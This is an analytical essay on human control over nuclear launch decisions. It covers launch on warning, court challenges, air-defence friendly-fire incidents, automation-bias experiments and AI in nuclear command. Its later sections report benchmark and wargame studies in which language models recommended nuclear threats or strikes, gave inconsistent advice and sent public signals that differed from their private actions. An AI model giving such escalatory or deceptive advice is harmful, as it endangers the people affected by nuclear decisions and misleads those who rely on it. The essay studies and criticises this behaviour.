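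The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons sets a vaguer standard. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* quotes its requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not rule out weapons that fire without individual approval, so the dispute is over what "appropriate" means for each weapon.

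### What turns approval into a decision

Approving a launch is a decision only if the person could have withheld approval for a good reason. The person needs time, information from outside the system, a real ability to refuse, and some knowledge of how the system can fail.

What matters for human control is the time left to think after the calls, the briefing and the authentication. Information is independent if it could contradict the report. In November 1979, a fifth screen showing the same false attack would not have helped the officers, but data directly from the satellites and radars exposed the error.

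Whether someone can refuse depends on the consequences of refusing as well as the rules. A president can legally ignore a warning of attack, but if the warning is true and the country keeps all its missiles in silos, it could lose the ability to retaliate.

People can recognise a failure more easily when they know how a system fails. In June 1980, the number of missiles on the screens jumped about in a way that no attack would cause. Plausible mistakes are harder to catch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, warns that leaders may not know that AI software has shaped the advice they receive, and that a crisis may leave no time to ask. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) questions what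 human control means if events move so fast that people must rely on the software to keep up.

Requiring a person to approve launches makes the system safer only to the extent that the person can tell false alarms from real ones. The effect can be calculated in the same way as for an additional sensor. In the earlier example, an alarm in a severe crisis had a 78 per cent chance of being real. If the leader launches after every alarm, 22 per cent of launches respond to an attack that is not happening. If the leader approves a launch after 95 per cent of real alarms and half of false ones, about 13 per cent of launches are mistakes. If the leader still approves after 95 per cent of real alarms but after only 5 per cent of false ones, the figure falls to between 1 and 2 per cent.

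### Does launch on warning already delegate the decision?

Critics of launch on warning argue that it has already given the decision to machines. In their view, a president with a few minutes cannot obtain any evidence beyond the sensors' report, and will therefore approve whatever response the report seems to require. They conclude that the government made the decision when it adopted the posture.

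The critics are right about how little time a president would have, but less convincing when they say the president would have nothing but the sensors' report. Leaders know whether there is a crisis, and they can ask whether the reported attack makes sense, as Petrov did when his system reported only five missiles. This knowledge is least useful in a severe crisis, when an attack would make sense.

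The report comes from officers as well as machines. The officers rate their confidence in it, and in 1979 and 1980 they dismissed the false alarms before any president had to respond. If the president only approves a report, those officers have made part of the decision. They have much more experience with false alarms than a president does, but they too would have only minutes, and at first only satellite data.

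The president's control also depends on the consequences of waiting. The president must decide whether the attack is real and how to respond. Sensors and officers mostly settle the first question, but a president who is confident that submarines could retaliate later can believe the report and still not fire. In a state that depends on an early launch, believing the report practically settles the response. The critics' argument is therefore strong for such a state but overstated for the United States, although a president with a deadline and a book of strike plans may not feel free to wait.

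### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, turned this argument into a constitutional claim in the 1980s. With support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985) heard the case in San Francisco on 10 July 1985.

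Johnson's complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that might lead to a retaliatory nuclear launch after an electronic warning but before conclusive confirmation that hostilities had begun. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that such a launch in peacetime would start a war without Congress, which alone has the power to declare one. She also argued that the president, as commander in chief, was unconstitutionally delegating a decision to a computer. She conceded that Congress could fix the first problem by approving launch on warning, but argued that this would not fix the second.

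This definition covers a computer that fires the missiles itself, but it also covers a president who hears the warning and gives the order, which is how the American system worked. To show that such a president had delegated anything, Johnson had to argue that a person with so little time can only ratify the warning. One judge took the theory more literally, as a claim that no human would be involved.

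John Penrose, representing the government, did not defend the wisdom of launch on warning. He said the issue was whether the policy belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some matters to Congress and the president. The Supreme Court set out tests for identifying such matters in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), including whether the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch and whether judges have a workable standard for resolving it.

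When Penrose said that Congress had approved the capability by funding it, a judge replied that funding did not count as approval. But the bench also suggested that the technology would be a powerful deterrent and that all machines, including cars, are fallible. Penrose described a missile from a submarine off Washington that might land in three minutes that year and perhaps 90 seconds the next. He meant this as a reason to let the government prepare a fast response, but it supports Johnson's argument at least as well, because no president could deliberate in 90 seconds.

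The district court dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 because it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions (Los Angeles Times, *The State*, 1985).

Johnson could hardly have supplied that evidence, because the war plan and Reagan's directive on launching under attack were both secret. The plan had contained a launch-under-attack option since 1979, but the directive said that the United States would not rely on launching on warning, so he might have lost on this point even with both documents.

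Other courts were reluctant to judge nuclear policy. A trial judge in New York held that courts had no manageable standards for reviewing the deployment of cruise missiles, and in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did not fault his analysis. Plaintiffs did better when they complained about something local. *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), summarised by Environmental Law Reporter, concerned radio towers for a network meant to keep working through nuclear explosions. The Ninth Circuit allowed people who lived near the towers or used the area to sue, but it did not require the Air Force to study the environmental effects of nuclear war.

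In 1985, a federal appeals court disposed of Johnson's suit over launch on warning without deciding whether a president who can only ratify a warning has made a decision. Launch on warning came before the court again in 1988, when Judge Beezer wrote the opinion on a California resident's challenge. The United States kept launch on warning as an option.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

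At the 1985 hearing, a judge asked whether it would matter if the missiles were meant to intercept other missiles rather than hit a hostile country. Brisson said it would, and that the suit did not cover such weapons. But crews have used air and missile defences in combat, so these systems provide the best evidence of what people do when a machine reports an attack and they have almost no time.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. It had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew told the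 captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what the instruments showed. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had judged the airliner to be no threat.

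*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. It says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. This account is too simple. Aegis had the right data, but the crew had to put the altitude and identification codes together themselves, and one of the codes in front of them was military. Better displays might have helped as much as greater trust in the machine.

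In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the crews relied on classifications by the system that were wrong. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and fired because they thought they were under attack. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its normal communications. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not covered false alarms enough. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

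On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer may have thought that someone would still have to decide whether to fire.

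The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny error rate endangered friendly pilots. The board recommended giving operators more control. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the friendly-fire shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

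A human was in the loop both when the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner and when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado. The *Vincennes* crew had accurate data on their own screens and the authority to hold fire, but too little time to sort out the contradictions. The Patriot battery had even less time and nobody outside the unit to ask.

### Star Wars, Golden Dome and the cost of a mistake

A weapon that hits missiles just after launch must act faster than a president can. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, included research on destroying Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. The engines burned for a few minutes, and the Soviet Union could have shortened that time by building faster-burning rockets.

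In April 1984, Robert Cooper, who directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that by the 1990s the decision to fire might be automatic. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error could provoke a real Soviet attack, and told the officials to suppose that the president made a mistake. When Cooper suggested that technology might prevent the president from making one, Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

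Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, raises the same question. His order calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles during the same early phase of flight, but does not specify who would authorise them to fire. Nobody could brief a president and obtain an order in that time, so the government would have to let the system fire automatically or authorise operators in advance. A president could still approve the rules and decide when to switch the system on, much as Soviet leaders were supposed to activate Perimeter in a crisis.

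This is easier to accept for an interceptor than for a nuclear missile because the harm from a mistake is usually much smaller. Suppose that the report of an attack has a probability *p* of being true, that firing brings a benefit *B* if it is true, and that firing does harm *C* if it is false. Firing makes sense if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

An interceptor might save a city, while a mistaken launch might waste only an expensive rocket. If the benefit is 1,000 times the harm, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being a warhead. A Patriot crew may have to weigh their own lives against those of a friendly aircrew. If the two losses would be about equal, the threshold for firing rises to about 50 per cent.

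For a nuclear missile, the benefit is only what the country gains by firing before the warheads land instead of afterwards, and the harm is an unprovoked nuclear attack. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the report must be at least 99 per cent certain. The unconfirmed alarm in the crisis example, at 78 per cent, would justify firing the interceptor or the Patriot but not the nuclear missile. (These ratios are invented, and someone who believes that only an early launch can preserve deterrence would choose a larger *B*.)

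An interceptor fired by mistake can still do harm. It could hit a rocket carrying astronauts, or an opponent could mistake a large salvo for the start of an attack. SDI researchers also worked on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, so firing it by mistake would have meant a nuclear detonation in space. In his order for Golden Dome, Trump also asked for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Striking a missile on the ground means attacking another country, and the harm from a mistake would be much closer to that of a mistaken launch on warning.

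### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Inquiries into shootings cannot show how common it is, because they examine only the cases that went wrong. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

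Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. They then usually received advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

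Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers they were able to change. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

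These figures measure reliance more than bias, since they include people who gave up a wrong answer. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing would be sensible to rely on a well-tested system.

Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad in a later comparison. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

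| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the second also counts trials in which the advice was right. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets seem to have used what they knew about the system's reliability, which is part of what a real decision requires.

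Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets already knew more about AI. They answered three years after the public sample, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The last row is hard to interpret, because people who ignored correct advice may have distrusted the algorithm or felt sure of their first answer. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat because the machine failed to report it.

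Trained officers may trust warnings too much or too little, depending on their experience. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. NORAD's officers handle harmless reports every day, which may make them slow to believe a real attack. Exercises usually simulate a real attack, so officers who know warnings mainly from exercises may be too quick to believe a false one. Identifying a picture in seven seconds, with no lives at stake, doesn't test either tendency very well.

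### Ordinary people as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, IFSH, studied the president's part of the decision in a virtual reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*. In the version that IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes, early-warning systems report that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. The player can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, and has 15 minutes to respond. A real president is estimated to have less than ten minutes.

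The researchers collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Kütt told *The Guardian* that most people chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond (quoted in Virtual Uncle, *You have full control of the United States’ arsenal of nuclear weaponry*). Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a summary for a Princeton seminar, the two argued that their results call into question whether a president under attack would decide as rationally as American policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, have deposited transcripts of what the participants did and said, so other researchers can check that interpretation.

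Many people support nuclear strikes even without a deadline, so choosing to retaliate does not by itself show that someone was irrational or short of time. Scientific American describes a 2017 survey in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56 per cent approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48 per cent if it would kill two million. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would have to give two groups the same warning but allow one of them hours to respond. The participants' complaint that they had to choose before they understood the situation is better evidence about haste than the strikes they chose.

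The simulation has also been used to persuade people. Global Zero, which wants to end launch on warning, promoted it in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. In that piece, Weiner says she hopes to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy as well as to study behaviour. She and Kütt have shown the simulation to members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Its use in advocacy does not discredit the results, but a scenario that presents a list of strikes and a countdown may encourage players to choose a strike.

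A real president would have intelligence reports, experienced advisers and responsibility for the deaths, any of which might make them more cautious than a volunteer in a headset. But a president might also be frightened for their own family, or trust the officers on the line more than a student trusts a simulated general. Nobody knows how these differences would balance out. The volunteers' lack of practice is a weaker reason to dismiss the results than it would be if they had been standing in for missile crews. Crews rehearse constantly, whereas a new president, or a successor who has just taken over, may have little more preparation than the volunteers had.

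## Artificial intelligence in warning, planning and advice

A president with a few minutes to decide depends on people and software that have already sorted the evidence. Armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of that sorting, but the term covers different kinds of software. Rule-based automation follows steps that programmers wrote in advance. Machine learning derives rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled sensor readings. Large language models apply machine learning to huge amounts of text, and can summarise reports, answer questions or recommend a course of action.

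### What nuclear commands use now

Rule-based automation is nearly as old as the warning system. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the BMEWS radars automatically filtered cluttered echoes and how software for the infrared satellites of the 1970s separated missile exhaust from background heat. The evidence for these uses is strong because official records document both the equipment and its failures. Engineers can in principle trace a mistake in such a program to a particular instruction or circuit, although NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault of November 1979.

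Most of the recent progress in AI comes from deep learning, a form of machine learning whose rules are millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote. This makes mistakes much harder to trace. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a European Leadership Network report, says that older AI techniques are already part of nuclear command systems but that deep learning would bring "a significantly different and larger set of challenges".

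According to Hays, American agencies are exploring AI to combine data from several sensors and to tell real threats from space debris and sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to track missiles through clutter, and the Pentagon's advanced research agency is developing software that would defend important networks by itself. All this is research, so it is weak evidence of what officers on a warning shift use today.

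American commanders have become more emphatic about their use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, who wrote a year later that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Because these statements are official, there is little reason to doubt that STRATCOM uses AI. But its mission includes intelligence, logistics and planning, and in that sentence Correll mentions only the analysis of "vast data streams", which does not establish that a learned model helps to judge whether an attack is under way.

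Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. A month later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) described AI's integration into "nuclear and nuclear-related weapon systems" as rapid. These accounts seem to contradict each other, but both can be right if most of the AI is in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis and conventional weapons. Shanahan considered such indirect integration all but certain. The boundary between these systems and nuclear command is also unclear, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems and many other systems feed data into them. In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the points where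 nuclear decisions are made.

There is less evidence about other countries. In a short editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command, but names no Chinese or Russian system.

Language models have spread quickly through the rest of the American defence establishment. The Pentagon launched a platform for them, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. The following March, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. There is no public evidence of a language model inside nuclear command, but one used elsewhere could influence a nuclear decision. An analyst might ask a model to summarise intelligence reports, a colleague might copy the summary into an assessment, and the assessment might reach the president's advisers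 with no sign that a model wrote part of it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

| Software | Typical work | Reported use in nuclear command | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | Filtering radar and infrared data | In use since the 1950s | Strong |
| Machine learning | Combining sensor data, analysing images | In use at STRATCOM; under study for warning | Good for general use, weak for warning |
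| Language models | Summarising reports, drafting options | No direct use publicly established | Indirect |

### More time or less

The argument for using AI in warning systems is that it would shorten the assessment that comes before the president's decision. If software cut two minutes from the assessment, a president who would have had eight minutes to decide would have ten. It might also screen out some false alarms before anyone had to react, including alarms caused by sunlight, like the one Petrov faced. When officers dismiss an alarm early, crews have less reason to start bomber engines in view of the other side's satellites. Hays adds that software could model how an adversary might respond and identify options that a tired staff had missed.

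Software can't slow a missile or bring it within range of the ground radars sooner, so a faster program would mostly deliver the same unconfirmed satellite report earlier. The extra minutes help if the president uses them to wait for the radars. Hays warns that using automation to speed up the process might instead lead officers to bypass the sensors they need for confirmation. He recommends that the United States put resilience ahead of speed, and points out that engineers designed the coded locks on nuclear weapons to slow people down.

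An opponent's reaction can also cancel out the time that AI saves. Shanahan's most worrying example is AI that reliably finds mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country that expected to lose these weapons would have a reason to fire at the first warning or even before it, and that danger would outweigh the benefit of two minutes saved in Nebraska. The opponent might react this way even if the technology did not work, because it would be judging a secret programme from rumours and public boasts.

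Another problem is that people are more likely to believe the rare mistakes of a system that is usually right. In the earlier example, an alarm in a severe crisis had a 78 per cent chance of being real. Suppose engineers add a machine-learning filter that removes nine in ten false alarms and only one in 100 real ones. An alarm that passes the filter then has about a 97 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose the false alarms in this crisis are of a kind missing from the training examples, and the filter lets them all through. Everyone on the call would believe the chance was 97 per cent when it was still 78 per cent.

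The argument that AI saves time is therefore strongest for routine work and slow crises, in which analysts have days to check what the software has found, and weakest for the last few minutes, when nobody can check much and automation bias is most dangerous.

### Training on attacks that have never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Training data drawn from NORAD's records for 1979 and 1980 would contain many harmless events, a handful of serious alarms and no attacks.

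Engineers can supplement the training data with test launches and simulated attacks, but the model will then learn the attacks they imagined. A real enemy would have good reason to attack differently and might feed the sensors misleading data. Old records also become less useful whenever a new satellite or radar with different quirks enters service.

The same shortage makes testing difficult. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that

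error rate < 3/*n* (approximately)

Testers would need to run a system through about 3,000 serious false alarms without an error to show that it would wrongly confirm fewer than one in 1,000. NORAD had four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. At that rate, the test would take more than 1,100 years. A computer could simulate 3,000 alarms in an afternoon, but this would measure only how well the system handles simulated alarms. Shanahan thinks that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

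Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, but one reason to trust them more than AI is that a person can reason about something new, as Petrov did about a reported attack with only five missiles. Language models may seem to have the same ability, since they can produce arguments about unfamiliar situations. But their advice in a nuclear crisis is hard to test because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Researchers have instead measured what the models recommend and how consistent their recommendations are.

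### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest such test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight language models. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international security wrote the scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

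The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They put each prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

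The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Two of the five options were nuclear, so a program that picked at random would have chosen one of them 40 per cent of the time.

The models' inconsistency is more troubling than their averages. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

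| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question, and it could advise one to use nuclear weapons and the other not to. Some of this inconsistency arises because the researchers ran the models at a "temperature" of 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer. A lower temperature would probably have made the answers more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Of the models tested, Gemini was the most consistent and the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 per cent of answers), but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9 per cent).

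Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because countries have different policies and Pakistan threatens early nuclear use. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korean behaviour might mistake a stereotype for intelligence about the country.

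More urgent wording had less effect. In one version, the researchers added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly.

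Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other subjects. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A government that tested a model only on escalation could fail to anticipate its advice on a treaty.

The multiple-choice format kept the models from doing much of what a good adviser does, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally, sending a private message or suggesting a delay. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 of the latter proposed cooperation with conditions. No officials answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with each other, or repeated their own answers a day later, more than 43 per cent of the time. All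 the prompts were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The benchmark also does not measure whether a person would follow the advice, which matters most if a human makes the decision.

### Simulated crises with deadlines

In a crisis, each side makes many moves and responds to the other's. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by J.-P. Rivera and colleagues, tried to reproduce this in wargames among invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the language models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested are now several generations old.

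*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one and told only that model.

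At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of moves. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

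Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The accident rule caused the other two cases by pushing GPT-5.2 up from a lower level, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had described its intended strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is total war. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

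If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance that GPT-5.2's six losses included all four open-ended games. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but there were few games, and each deadline belonged to a particular story, such as a regime about to fall. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The result still matters for testing, because a military could easily test a model in unhurried exercises and then rely on it in an emergency.

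The 95 per cent figure is not a forecast of what AI would do with real weapons. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner and nobody died, so the models may have been playing a role that the scenario invited. Payne suggests that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that their training material includes too much Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons. His data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

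Accounting for the number of decisions in each game also makes the figure look more consistent with the benchmark. An average game had about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would involve it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the interaction between the players, the instructions and the deadlines.

Human players have generally been more restrained. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, at most 21 per cent of teams in any group used nuclear weapons, though the scenario was different and each team wrote only two plans. Jensen and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a game about a US-Chinese crisis in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

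By October 2026, newer models had superseded all three of Payne's and at least six of the benchmark's eight: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM, GPT and Llama. The percentages therefore no longer describe the best systems. They may still describe the models a cautious military uses, since approving software for secret work can take a long time. Each new version would need its own test, and a government could not assume that a more capable model would be more restrained.

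### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments reported this non-binding understanding in separate accounts of their meeting. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some promise of this kind. Some of the promises cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information behind it.

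| State | Promise | Does it cover information and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use; endorsed a 2024 summit text with the British and French wording | Yes, through the summit text |
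| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024); humans take "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | Not expressly |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | Not expressly |

The Trump administration has kept its predecessor's position. *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that a senior defence official told the Washington Post in February 2026 that it "remains the Department's policy" to have a human in the loop. The administration's report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference in May is firmer evidence. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress had already made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's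 order. That principle covers how an order is carried out, so it would not stop a misleading summary from persuading the president to give one.

Governments have been much less willing to accept rules from outside. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations summary, it demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

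Four of the states that voted no had made very similar promises, so their votes are weak evidence that they want to automate a launch. They more likely objected to having the Assembly set the terms, in a text that also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Russia has separately opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

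Other forums have produced little. The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and informal UN exchanges on military AI were inconclusive, according to Kimball. A draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final 2023 version omitted it.

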